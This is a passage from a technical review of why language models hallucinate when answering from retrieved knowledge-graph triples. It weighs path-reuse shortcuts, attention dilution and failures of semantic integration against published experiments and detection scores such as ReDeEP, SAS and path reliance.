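Models can also take shortcuts that don't come from the prompt. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial graphs. Each prompt listed some of a graph's links and asked for a route between two nodes. Early in training, or when they had seen few examples, the models often used links that existed in the full graph but not in the prompt. Given John → Kim → Scott, a model might go directly from John to Scott. Dai and colleagues call this "path reuse", because the model repeats a connection it has memorised. They also trained models to find routes when the prompt listed no links. After long training, these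 models increasingly skipped intermediate nodes, and on one type of graph their accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.85. The experiments tracked the models' routes, not their attention. A memorised link from John to Scott has no tokens in the prompt, so a measure of attention to the path triples can't detect it directly.

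## The view that attention spread too widely causes hallucination

The opposite explanation is that attention is spread too widely. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so every triple in the prompt takes part of that total, even if it is irrelevant to the question. If the prompt contains many irrelevant triples, the relevant one may get so little attention that the head's output is a mixture of many facts, with too little of the relevant one for the model to answer reliably. On this view, hallucinated answers should have lower path reliance than correct ones, whereas the shortcut argument predicts higher.

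Developers of graph retrieval systems often assume that attention spread too widely causes hallucination. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025) write in *Align-GRAG* that irrelevant retrieved information hinders a model's attention to useful knowledge, especially in dense graphs, where retrieval usually extends to neighbouring nodes. They give this as a reason to prune the subgraph but cite no measurements of attention to support it.

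### How irrelevant facts dilute attention

Suppose a head gives each of n irrelevant tokens the same raw score s, and gives one relevant token a score that is higher by a margin Δ. Softmax then gives the relevant token

share = e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + n·e^s)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s+Δ) leaves

share = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−Δ))

The share depends only on the margin and the number of irrelevant tokens. The formula also works for whole triples if they all have the same length and the tokens within each triple have equal scores.

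| Margin Δ | Share with n = 19 | Share with n = 100 | Share with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The column for n = 19 corresponds to a 20-triple subgraph with one path triple. At a margin of 5, dilution is mild in that subgraph but severe with 1,000 irrelevant triples. If n grows tenfold, the relevant triple needs a margin larger by ln 10, or about 2.3, to keep the same share of attention.

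A small share of attention doesn't have to produce a wrong answer, because the head's output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose these all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With Δ = 5 and n = 1,000, the relevant token contributes a vector of length 0.13. The irrelevant tokens hold 87% of the attention, but it is divided among so many directions that their contributions add up to a vector of length only about 0.03. The relevant fact is still the clearest signal in the output, although parametric memory could outweigh a signal this weak. Irrelevant tokens do more damage if their value vectors point in similar directions, as those of many directors' names might.

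Irrelevant tokens also do more damage when their scores are close to the relevant token's. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured this margin in Llama-3.1-8B, using the few heads that respond most strongly to the passage with the answer. That passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. The two margins differed by 5.83 on average, so one token of an on-topic passage takes as much attention as about 340 tokens of filler. If a tenth of the text around the answer is on-topic and the rest is filler, that tenth gets about 97% of the attention that doesn't go to the answer.

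Retrieved triples are almost always on-topic because retrieval selects them for closeness to the question. For "Who directed Inception?", the triple stating that Nolan directed Interstellar has the right relation and person, so it probably draws more attention away from the correct triple than a fact about an unrelated film would.

### How a trained model can stay focused

By learning larger margins, a model can avoid dilution up to some input length, at least in a few specialised heads. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proves that the raw scores are bounded in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, so every head eventually disperses as the input grows. How soon this happens depends on the head's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread in the small model Gemma 2B averaged 5.69 across heads, and the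 largest was 14.78.

Judging by these numbers, the limit seems to matter little for a short list of triples. Suppose a head with the average spread gives its highest score to all eight tokens of triple 1 and its lowest score to everything else. The triple would get 37% of the attention in a 4,000-token prompt, but 89% in a 300-token prompt, which is closer to the size of Li and colleagues' film subgraphs. A head with a spread of 14.78 could give the triple nearly all of its attention in either prompt.

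In practice the irrelevant scores vary, and one of them may be high by chance. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model the scores of N distractors as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For accuracy to stay high, the score of the relevant fact must then grow with N at least as fast as σ√(2 ln N), which is roughly 3.0σ for 100 distractors and 3.7σ for 1,000. N counts only the distractors that could realistically score close to the relevant fact, so a long prompt with few of them can be safer than a short one with many.

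Before a head can give the right triple a high score, the model has to recognise that the triple is relevant. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) points out that attention compares tokens in pairs, whereas relevance often depends on several tokens together, so the model needs several layers to determine it. In a two-step question such as "Which other film did the director of Inception make?", nothing distinguishes "Interstellar directed_by Christopher Nolan" from a triple about another director's film until the model has identified Nolan as Inception's director. Dilution should therefore be a greater danger at the second step than at the first.

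Sharpening attention in a model that is already trained doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues divided the raw attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9, which widens every gap between scores by 11%. Accuracy fell at every proportion of on-topic passages they tested, perhaps because the model had learned to work with the original scores. Training with a sharper function works better, at least on artificial tasks. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens.

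### Adding irrelevant facts to the prompt

Two studies of knowledge graphs added false or irrelevant facts and recorded how often the systems still answered correctly. In *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model write 30 paths of irrelevant and incorrect information for each question, then added them to the paths that the retrieval system RoG had found. F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 70.75 to 68.81 on WebQSP and from 54.95 to 53.72 on ComplexWebQuestions.

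A drop of one or two points from 30 extra paths is smaller than we would expect if dilution were a main cause of errors. However, the model was a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on both question sets, so it may have learned to ignore such noise, and a model without that fine-tuning might do worse.

Guo and colleagues also found that average F1 rises and then falls as the number of retrieved paths increases. They didn't vary the number of paths for the same question, so the fall could come from dilution or from differences between the questions. Well-connected entities produce more paths, and questions about them may be harder for other reasons, such as having more answers to list.

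*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) inserted plausible but corrupted triples into the graph itself, either within two steps of the entities in the question or anywhere in the graph built for that question. Accuracy generally fell more gradually when the triples could be anywhere, because fewer of them touched the path to the answer. Their location therefore mattered as well as their number. But the triples also misled the retrieval step, so part of the loss probably came from facts that never reached the language model.

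These accuracy results don't show that attention spread out, because a model that fixed all its attention on one false triple would lose accuracy too. Guo and colleagues examined attention separately, in a layer just above the middle of the model, and found that paths containing the correct answer received more attention on average than other paths. The model could therefore distinguish useful facts from useless ones to some extent.

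### Experiments that measured attention to the evidence

The closest test of the dilution argument used simple statements that resemble triples. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer prompt and asked for the code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral text, such as random numbers, or more sentences of the same form about rivers and other things. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

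Neutral text hardly reduced accuracy, with Qwen2.5-1.5B remaining 96% to 100% accurate in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When sentences of the same form filled the same space, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were at least 97% accurate without any such sentences and 25% to 52% accurate with one or more.

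Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. Its share was 0.51 to 0.77, depending on the model, but fell to between 0.17 and 0.31 when competing sentences surrounded the evidence. The logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while the logarithm of prompt length explained only 2% to 8%. But the logarithm of the share explained 2% to 10% when no sentence contradicted the evidence.

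This is good evidence that attention on the relevant fact predicts errors, but weaker evidence that spreading attention causes them. Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed. More importantly, a prompt that gives two codes for the river doesn't indicate which is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The split in attention may reflect the prompt's ambiguity rather than a fault in the model.

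Gao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by removing any distracting passage that contained the answer. They kept prompts at 128,000 tokens and gradually replaced easy passages with on-topic ones. With Qwen2.5-7B and filler as the easy text, the first 10% of on-topic passages accounted for 58% of the total accuracy loss on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The dilution formula predicts this pattern because a few closely competing passages can receive most of the attention, leaving less for later ones to divert.

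When they shortened the prompts instead, removing unrelated passages helped as much as removing on-topic ones, until almost no on-topic passages remained. Length itself seems to matter here, unlike in Liu's results, perhaps because the prompts were four times as long as Liu's longest and contained real text. Neither result on length is much evidence about a list of 20 triples.

Attention can also go to a single distraction. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines attention in simple arithmetic problems with a misleading sentence added, such as one about the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. Models paid far more attention to the misleading sentence when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that blocking attention to words describing either the distracting objects or the target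 object sharply changed accuracy.

In most of these experiments, facts that competed closely with the right one caused the harm, and large amounts of harmless text had little effect. That pattern is closer to allocation C in the earlier example, where one wrong triple took most of the attention, than to allocation B, where attention was spread evenly. Like path reliance, Liu's measure can't be used to distinguish the two allocations, because it records how much attention the evidence lost but not where that attention went.

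### Retrieved text that draws attention away from an image

In vision-language models, which answer questions about images, attention can shift away from the image even when the added text is useful. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers based on the image alone with answers based on the image and relevant retrieved text. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, adding the text reduced attention to the image in the last layer by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. Within the image, attention also moved from the relevant region towards the background. Retrieval improved average accuracy, but some answers that were correct without the text were wrong with it.

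Their remedy puts one copy of the question right after the image and another after the text, then blends the first copy's attention to the image into the second's. Across three question sets, this raised accuracy by up to 4.76, 9.20 and 6.18 percentage points over ordinary retrieval, and it corrected up to 74.68% of the failures. This suggests that the lost attention mattered, although repeating the question may account for part of the gain.

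Total attention is also fixed when the input is triples, so every added triple must take some weight from the rest of the prompt. But the size of the fall can't be applied to triples, because they all have the same format and compete for attention on more equal terms than an image and a paragraph do. The fall is also an average over the whole dataset, including questions that retrieval helped the models answer, so a drop in attention to one source is not in itself a sign of error. If the new text contains the answer, the model should attend to it.

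Irrelevant input can interfere with a model's answer even when the model can identify the right evidence. In *Back to the Question* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about simple scenes fell from 70.7% with one image to 36.4% with five irrelevant images added. Yet when asked which image was relevant, the model chose correctly 99.4% of the time. Removing the other images after a correct choice fully restored its accuracy.

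### Broad attention combined with weak alignment

Li and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly that broad attention is most harmful when the model also fails to take in the meaning of the facts. On their one-step film questions, answers with low path reliance and low SAS had the highest hallucination rate of the four groups. They attribute this to the model relying on "scattered and weakly grounded signals".

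The safest of the four groups combined low path reliance with high SAS, so low path reliance alone was not the problem. The 2025 paper calls this combination the "ideal case", and in 2026 Li and colleagues attribute its low risk to the model taking in the wider context. In their account, whether broad attention helps or harms a model depends on whether it understands what it reads.

The dilution formula can't explain this difference. Even in the group with the most hallucinations, the path triples received about 85% of the measured attention, so other facts had not drawn much of it away. Low path reliance also doesn't show how the rest of the attention was distributed, so the signals may not have been scattered.

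### Questions that need broad attention

Some questions can't be answered from one triple, so spreading attention is the right thing to do. Suppose a subgraph of 20 triples contains ten films that Nolan directed, and the question asks for all of them. If m relevant triples each score Δ above n irrelevant ones, their combined share is

m / (m + n·e^(−Δ))

With m = 10, n = 10 and Δ = 5, the relevant triples together get 99% of the attention, but each gets only 10%. The entropy is about 2.3 nats, compared with 0.7 nats for a question with the same margin but only one relevant triple among 20. A rule that treated high entropy as a warning sign would flag this head, even though almost none of its attention goes to irrelevant triples.

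When a film question has several answers, the model lists them one name at a time, so it could focus on a single triple while writing each name. But to choose the next name or decide that the list is complete, it has to take into account all the relevant triples and the names it has already written.

Liu's results also mean something different when the answer is a list. Two codes for one river contradict each other, but a film can have more than one actor. "Inception starring Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Inception starring Elliot Page" have the same subject and relation with different objects. Both are correct answers to "Who starred in Inception?", so a complete answer requires splitting attention between them.

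Counting questions depend on every matching fact as well. *Softmax is not Enough* distinguishes "sharp" functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs regardless of the total, from functions such as the average, which depend on all of them. By this definition, "How many films did Nolan direct?" is not sharp, unlike "Who directed Inception?" Vasylenko and colleagues acknowledge that sparse attention with fixed settings may ignore too many tokens when many are relevant. They therefore let each head learn how sharply to focus as the input grows, and in a small language model different heads learned clearly different patterns.

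Removing facts to reduce competition carries a similar risk. Guo and colleagues pruned the triples that SubgraphRAG had retrieved for WebQSP, using PageRank, which ranks entities by how well connected they are. F1 fell from 64.65 to 50.65, probably because PageRank discarded facts that the model needed, since a well-connected entity isn't necessarily relevant to the question. Their own filter, which used attention scores and then a language model, raised F1 from 64.65 to 68.40.

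## The view that the failure lies in integration, not in where attention goes

A model can attend to the right fact and still answer wrongly, because attention weights don't determine what a head transmits or what later layers do with it. Suppose a head gives triple 1 most of its attention just before the model names the director of Inception. The head might transmit information about the film but almost nothing about Nolan. Or it might transmit Nolan's name correctly, but a later feed-forward layer might add stronger support for Steven Spielberg from parametric memory. Both are failures of semantic integration, the step that carries retrieved facts into the internal states that produce the answer.

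On this view, correct and hallucinated answers can have the same attention weights, so neither path reliance nor attention entropy would distinguish them. The difference should appear in the internal vectors.

Sun, Zang and colleagues developed this account in *ReDeEP* (2024) for models that answer from retrieved documents. They analysed Llama-2-7b-chat, the model Li and colleagues later used, on RAGTruth. RAGTruth is a collection of answers, news summaries and descriptions of data records in which people marked the hallucinations, and it contains no knowledge graphs.

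### ReDeEP's measures of context and memory

The external context score measures how closely a response resembles the text that a head attended to. For each head and each response token, Sun and colleagues do the following:

1. Select the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights.
2. Average these tokens' vectors from the model's last layer, which gives a vector e.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between e and the response token's own last-layer vector x.

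external context score = cos(e, x)

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts a vector from inside the model into word probabilities as if it had already reached the output. Applying the lens just before and just after the feed-forward network gives two sets of probabilities, p and q. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

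parametric knowledge score = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score is 0 if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged. Both scores for a whole response are averages over its tokens.

Sun and colleagues use these scores to study copying heads and knowledge feed-forward layers. Copying heads are attention heads that tend to make the words they attend to more likely to appear next. The researchers identify these heads from the model's weights alone, by estimating whether the matrix linking attended words to output words has mostly positive eigenvalues. Knowledge feed-forward layers are the late layers whose parametric knowledge scores correlate most strongly with hallucination. Because the layers are selected for this correlation, it isn't separate evidence that they store the knowledge responsible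 for hallucination.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in heads that copy more, with a correlation of 0.41 across heads. Parametric knowledge scores in the later layers were higher on hallucinated responses.

The 1,006 heads are not 1,006 independent pieces of evidence, because all of them use the same vector x. If x moves away from the retrieved text when the model hallucinates, nearly every head's score will fall, wherever the head attends. The score therefore mixes where attention goes with what the final state contains. The film example shows how this makes it ambiguous:

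| Triple the head attends to | Model's answer | Expected external context score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (director) | Christopher Nolan | High |
| 1 (director) | Steven Spielberg | Low |
| 2 (release year) | Christopher Nolan | Low |
| 3 (actor) | Leonardo DiCaprio | High |

The Spielberg answer scores low because the model fails after attention, as expected under the integration view. But a correct answer can also score low if this head attends elsewhere, and a wrong answer can score high if the model copies it from the wrong triple.

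A second version of the detector divides the retrieved text and the response into chunks. It finds the pairs with the most attention between them and compares their meaning using a separate embedding model. On RAGTruth it detected Llama-2-7b-chat's hallucinations better than the token version, with an AUC of 0.746 against 0.733. But its context score doesn't use the answering model's internal vectors. It shows that hallucinated text resembles the attended text less, which would be true of most unsupported statements whatever caused them.

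### Whether attention had found the right text

An appendix to *ReDeEP* tests more directly whether models lose information after attending to it. Sun and colleagues took hallucinated responses, split the source documents into passages, and found the passage that received the highest average attention while the model wrote the hallucinated part. GPT-4o then judged whether this passage could be evidence of a conflict in the response, and answered yes in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had usually found the right information and lost it afterwards.

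This is the most direct evidence for their view, but they don't report how often a randomly chosen passage would pass the same test. In a short document, it could pass often. A passage can also rank first with only a small share of the total attention, so the result is compatible with dilution.

They also intervened in the model by replacing the raw attention scores in the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers from a normal distribution and then applying softmax as usual, which removed any meaningful pattern of attention. This lowered the probability of truthful responses much more than doing the same to neighbouring heads in the same layers. The experiment shows that truthful answers depend on where copying heads attend, but not that information disappears after a head has attended correctly. Testing that would require holding the attention weights fixed and changing only what the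 heads transmit or what later layers do with it.

A second intervention comes closer to this test. Multiplying the output of the five most relevant knowledge feed-forward layers by ten also reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same change did in nearby layers. But a tenfold increase is extreme, and the experiment measured the probability of truthful text, not how often the model hallucinated.

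Sun and colleagues' method for reducing hallucination, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), does not change the attention weights. When the combined score for a token passes a threshold, AARF amplifies the output of the copying heads and shrinks that of the knowledge feed-forward layers. On RAGTruth with the two Llama-2 models, it multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the layers' output by 0.2. Using GPT-4o to compare answers produced with and without AARF, Sun and colleagues report that it reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent", but they give no hallucination rates. Because AARF makes both changes at once, we can't tell which one helped. Amplifying the heads would also help if attention had been too dispersed, since it strengthens a weak signal from the right passage.

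Recent experiments on simpler tasks provide better evidence of failure after attention. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to report whether a letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. When they missed a match, their attention was on the right line. The researchers trained a classifier to read the answer from the attention heads' outputs. In 41% to 57% of the misses, it already found the wrong answer there. In another 27% to 43%, it found the right answer, but that answer was lost in later layers. At least in this task, then, errors can arise both in the heads' outputs and in later layers.

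The same kind of error can have different causes in different models. *When Context Changes* (2026) used prompts that assign values to variables and later replace some of them. When Qwen wrongly gave an old value, its attention to old assignments was about 18 to 21 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. For Llama, the difference was between −0.5 and 2.8 points, so it may have been zero. When either model failed, a classifier could still read the current value from its internal vectors. This shows that the models hadn't completely lost the information, but not that they were using it.

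*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) found a similar separation in audio models. In long conversations, information about an earlier sound remained recoverable from deep layers, but the models' failures were not explained by how much attention they paid to that sound or by how concentrated their attention was.

Attention predicted errors much better in Liu's river-code experiments, where other sentences contradicted the right one. But even there, accuracy didn't fall in proportion to attention. Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half the attention it normally gave the evidence before its accuracy fell abruptly. In all five models, accuracy then fell faster than a simple calculation from the attention weights would predict. Later layers may have amplified the effect, but Liu's measurements of eight heads may also have missed part of it.

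### Whether parametric memory overrides the facts

*ReDeEP* attributes hallucination partly to feed-forward layers that add too much parametric knowledge. Its parametric knowledge score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, not how much knowledge the layer adds. Suppose the logit lens gives "Nolan" a probability of 0.7 and "Spielberg" 0.3 before a feed-forward layer. If the layer reverses these probabilities, the score is 0.08. If it pushes equally hard towards "Nolan", the probability of "Nolan" rises to 0.93 and the score is 0.045. A layer that adds just as much knowledge therefore gets a lower score when that knowledge agrees with the context.

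This could explain an apparent contradiction with later work. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream when a model writing a report cites a source by number. In the two Llama models they tested, these vectors were longer for correct citations than for hallucinated ones. They argue that strong feed-forward activity is constructive when it works together with attention. A long vector that confirms the existing prediction would raise their measure but hardly affect the one in *ReDeEP*.

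The two tasks also differ, because parametric memory might hold a film's director but can't hold the number a prompt assigns to a source. It is unclear whether the longer vectors at these numbers represent stored facts. Dassen and colleagues also argue that the logit lens is an unreliable way to read a model's internal state. They object that the external context score includes the whole prompt and its attention sink, but the published formula selects only from the retrieved text.

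If models failed because memory overrode the context, their wrong answers should often be the remembered ones. *MemoReason* (2026) tested this by replacing the facts in documents with fictitious ones. The models became less accurate, but their wrong answers were rarely the original facts. Familiar content seems to help models reason, which is different from memory replacing what they have read.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single provided source at least 94% of the time, even when it contradicted the knowledge they were most certain of, which should be the hardest for a prompt to displace. That situation resembles a prompt with one retrieved subgraph and no encouragement to use outside knowledge.

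Override is an especially weak explanation for errors about well-known films. The graph and the model's memory usually both list Christopher Nolan as the director of Inception, so a model that ignored the graph would still answer correctly. Memory produces an error only when the model has learned something false or incomplete, which is more likely for obscure films. In a related finding, Sun and colleagues observed that when Llama-2-7b-chat could answer correctly without any documents, its external context scores were higher and its parametric knowledge scores lower than in hallucinated responses.

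The memory score also adds little to their detector in some tests. When the token version was tested on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7b-chat, the AUC was 0.723 with the context score alone and 0.733 with both scores. Across three models and both versions of the detector, the context score alone always beat the memory score alone on RAGTruth. On Dolly, a second set of questions with accurate source documents, each score was better in half of the comparisons.

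A model can also draw on a third source, the text it has already written. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced this influence with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from a word the model has written and distributes its score backwards through the layers to the earlier tokens, keeping the total constant at each layer. Unlike attention weights, the resulting scores reflect the value vectors and feed-forward layers. Hallucinated fragments depended more on the model's earlier text, and less on the retrieved context, than supported fragments did.

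To check the method, Hu and colleagues removed fragments from the input in 100 examples. Removing high-relevance fragments changed the output substantially, while removing low-relevance ones had almost no effect. On Llama-7B's RAGTruth responses, their detector reached an F1 of 76.6%, against 73.5% for the best earlier method they tested. But their detector passes the selected fragments to a language model already trained to judge whether one text supports another, so part of its accuracy comes from comparing the texts.

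When a graph question has one short answer, the model writes almost no text that could mislead it later. The risk is greater when it lists many films. After writing several of Nolan's titles, it might add "Dunkirk" because the name fits the list, even though no triple contains it.

### Attempts to measure integration better

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) point out in *LUMINA* that a score can correlate with hallucination without measuring how much a model uses its context. They replace the retrieved documents with random ones and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change, which should be a lot if the documents matter. To measure the use of memory, they track how late in the layers the final prediction forms.

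They then check whether these scores behave as expected. For example, the context score should be higher for answers written with documents than without them, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. All four predictions held in all four models. These checks are necessary but not sufficient, because a flawed score could also pass them, and with more than 65,000 tokens even small differences are statistically significant. Replacing the documents shows whether they affect the answer, but if they don't, we can't tell from this test whether attention missed them or a later stage discarded them.

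*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps the structure of *ReDeEP* but bases both scores on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Small classifiers called probes estimate this value from the internal vectors, so the model doesn't have to answer many times. The context score compares the estimate for a response token with those for the tokens it attended to, and the memory score is the change in the estimate across a feed-forward layer. Because these scores compare levels of uncertainty rather than content, a response could match its source in uncertainty while stating a different fact.

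The improvement was small. Wang reports gains in accuracy of more than 3% over *ReDeEP*, but the published results show gains of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five comparisons and a loss of 1.2 points in the sixth. One intervention is also hard to interpret. Setting the output of eight randomly chosen feed-forward networks to zero lowered the hallucination scores. But the memory score measures how much such a network changes the model's state, so it must fall to zero for any of these layers that it covers, even if the model still hallucinates.

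Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for signs of hallucination without specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their detector, RAGLens, selects the features that are most informative about whether a response is hallucinated. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, it reached an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.746 for *ReDeEP*. The unprocessed internal vectors worked about as well when the detector could use many of their dimensions, so the information doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

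One feature in Llama-3.1-8B becomes active when the model is about to give an unsupported number or date. In a published example, the model has written "at the age of" about a person whose age isn't in the source. It continued with "25" when the feature was set to zero, and with "an unspecified age" when the feature was set to a high positive value. Strengthening a feature that predicts hallucination therefore prevented one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature represents the model's awareness that a detail may be unsupported. This is a case study, but it shows why an internal signal that accompanies hallucination need not cause it.

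For question answering and summaries, the signal was strongest around the middle layers, whereas *ReDeEP* places the override in later ones. This doesn't settle where errors begin, because RAGLens reads the internal vectors of a response that already exists. Some features become active only at or after the hallucinated word, so they may reflect an error the model has already made.

The results also suggest caution in applying findings about ordinary text to triples. In the part of RAGTruth closest to a list of triples, models describe structured data records. On this task, the signal was about equally strong at every depth. A Llama-2-7B detector trained on question answering had an AUC of 0.661 on this task, compared with 0.845 for one trained on it.

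### Semantic alignment on knowledge graphs

Li and colleagues designed SAS to extend this line of research to graphs. In their 2026 version, they describe it as a measure of whether feed-forward layers take in the retrieved facts, and they interpret a low score as a return to parametric memory. Correct answers had higher scores on average, for example 0.395 compared with 0.342 for hallucinated answers on two-step MetaQA questions. On one-step questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.15, so SAS accounted for about 2% of the variation.

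However, SAS doesn't isolate the feed-forward layers, because its top-layer vectors also include contributions from attention. A low score could come from attention to the wrong triples, from heads that transmit too little, or from a later override. Li and colleagues also don't measure parametric memory separately, for example by asking the model the same questions without the triples.

Shared words are a more basic problem. The triples that SAS uses always include the correct answer, so the answer "Christopher Nolan" may resemble the triple "Inception directed_by Christopher Nolan" just because both contain his name.

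A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a triple has eight tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the answer's vector is identical to that of "Nolan". The average of the eight vectors has length 1/√8, and its cosine similarity with the answer is

(1/8) / (1/√8) = 1/√8 ≈ 0.35

One shared token alone produces a score of 0.35, close to the median SAS of 0.374 on one-step questions. Real vectors are not at right angles, so the match may be a coincidence. But in this simplified model, SAS only measures whether the answer's name appears in the triples. "Dunkirk" would score 0, and a wrong name from the triples would score as high as the right one.

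Li and colleagues state that controlled analyses rule out "superficial lexical overlap" as an explanation for both of their measures. The two analyses they cite don't test this. One shuffles the non-path triples and the other adds neighbouring facts to the path. Both recalculate only path reliance, not SAS, and neither changes any words.

One could test the effect of shared words by removing the answer's name from the triples before encoding them, or by comparing correct answers only with wrong answers that also appear in the prompt. If SAS still separated correct answers from wrong ones, that would be better evidence of integration. Zhu and colleagues found that hidden states added little to their detector, which is another reason for doubt, although they didn't test SAS.

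## Whether dispersion or focus carries the higher risk in the direct tests

The shortcut argument predicts more hallucinations when path reliance is high, and the dilution argument predicts more when it is low. The tests by Li and colleagues support each prediction for one type of question. Among answers with low SAS, the hallucination rate was higher with low path reliance on one-step questions and with high path reliance on two-step questions.

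### Hallucination rates in the four groups

In the one-step test, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 5,000 random questions from MetaQA's validation set, each with a subgraph of 20 triples. Li and colleagues labelled the answers using their F1 threshold of 0.3 and split them into four groups at the medians of path reliance (0.727) and SAS (0.374). In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on two-step MetaQA questions and on 2,000 questions about tables from WikiTableQuestions.

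| Path reliance | SAS | One-step | Two-step | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

On one-step questions, SAS ranks the groups more clearly than path reliance does, because both low-SAS groups had higher hallucination rates than both high-SAS groups. Answers with high path reliance were wrong about twice as often as those with low path reliance when SAS was high, but about half as often when SAS was low. Li and colleagues called the low-SAS result "counterintuitive" because they had expected a narrow focus on the path to do more harm.

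On two-step questions, path reliance ranks the groups by hallucination rate more clearly than SAS does. Both groups with high path reliance hallucinated more often than both groups with low path reliance. Among answers with low SAS, the rate was 54.4% when path reliance was high and 18.4% when it was low. High SAS gave limited protection, since the group high on both measures hallucinated twice as often as the group low on both.

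The tests of average scores show the same change. On one-step questions, the absolute t value for the difference between correct and hallucinated answers was 10.96 for SAS and 3.31 for path reliance. On two-step questions, it was 6.28 for SAS and 8.60 for path reliance. If both measures cover the same answers, the ratio of their t values equals the ratio of their differences measured in standard deviations, so SAS separated the answers 3.3 times as strongly as path reliance on one-step questions, and path reliance separated them 1.4 times as strongly as SAS on two-step questions.

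The tables add little evidence on this question. The model got about 84% of these questions wrong, and the four rates lie within 7 percentage points of each other. The published percentages exactly fit groups of 321, 679, 321 and 679 answers, in the order of the table above. With groups of that size, the 1.7-point difference between the low/low and high/low groups could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues don't report how many two-step questions they used, but the number was probably small. Their rates match 32 hallucinations in 88 answers, 19 in 128, 16 in 87 and 68 in 125, or 428 answers in total. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but the t values also suggest a few hundred answers. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced MetaQA with 14,872 two-step validation questions. If the test had used all of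 them, path reliance would need a standard deviation of about 0.6 to give a t value of 8.60. With 428 answers, it would need only 0.10, which is more plausible because the four group averages all lie between 0.616 and 0.822.

Even with so few answers, the reversal is too large to be chance. The two low-SAS groups differ by 36 points, with a standard error of about 6. The smaller differences are less certain. Among two-step answers with low path reliance, the rates for high and low SAS differ by only 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 5, so SAS may have made no difference there.

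### Which patterns hold across the tests

Beyond their one-step results, Li and colleagues ran additional checks with two newer models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), three-step MetaQA questions, ComplexWebQuestions, and changes to the order of the triples and the definition of the path. They write that in all these checks "the SSR–SAS relationship and quadrant structure remain consistent", where SSR is path reliance and a quadrant is one of the four groups. They published no hallucination rates by group for any of these checks.

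The paper describes some results without giving the rates, so we can't tell how much the groups differed. On three-step questions, the low/low group had the highest hallucination rate, as on one-step questions. On ComplexWebQuestions, the groups ranked in the same order as on one-step questions, with low/high having the lowest rate. For the Qwen3 models, the paper reports only that the low-SAS groups hallucinated more.

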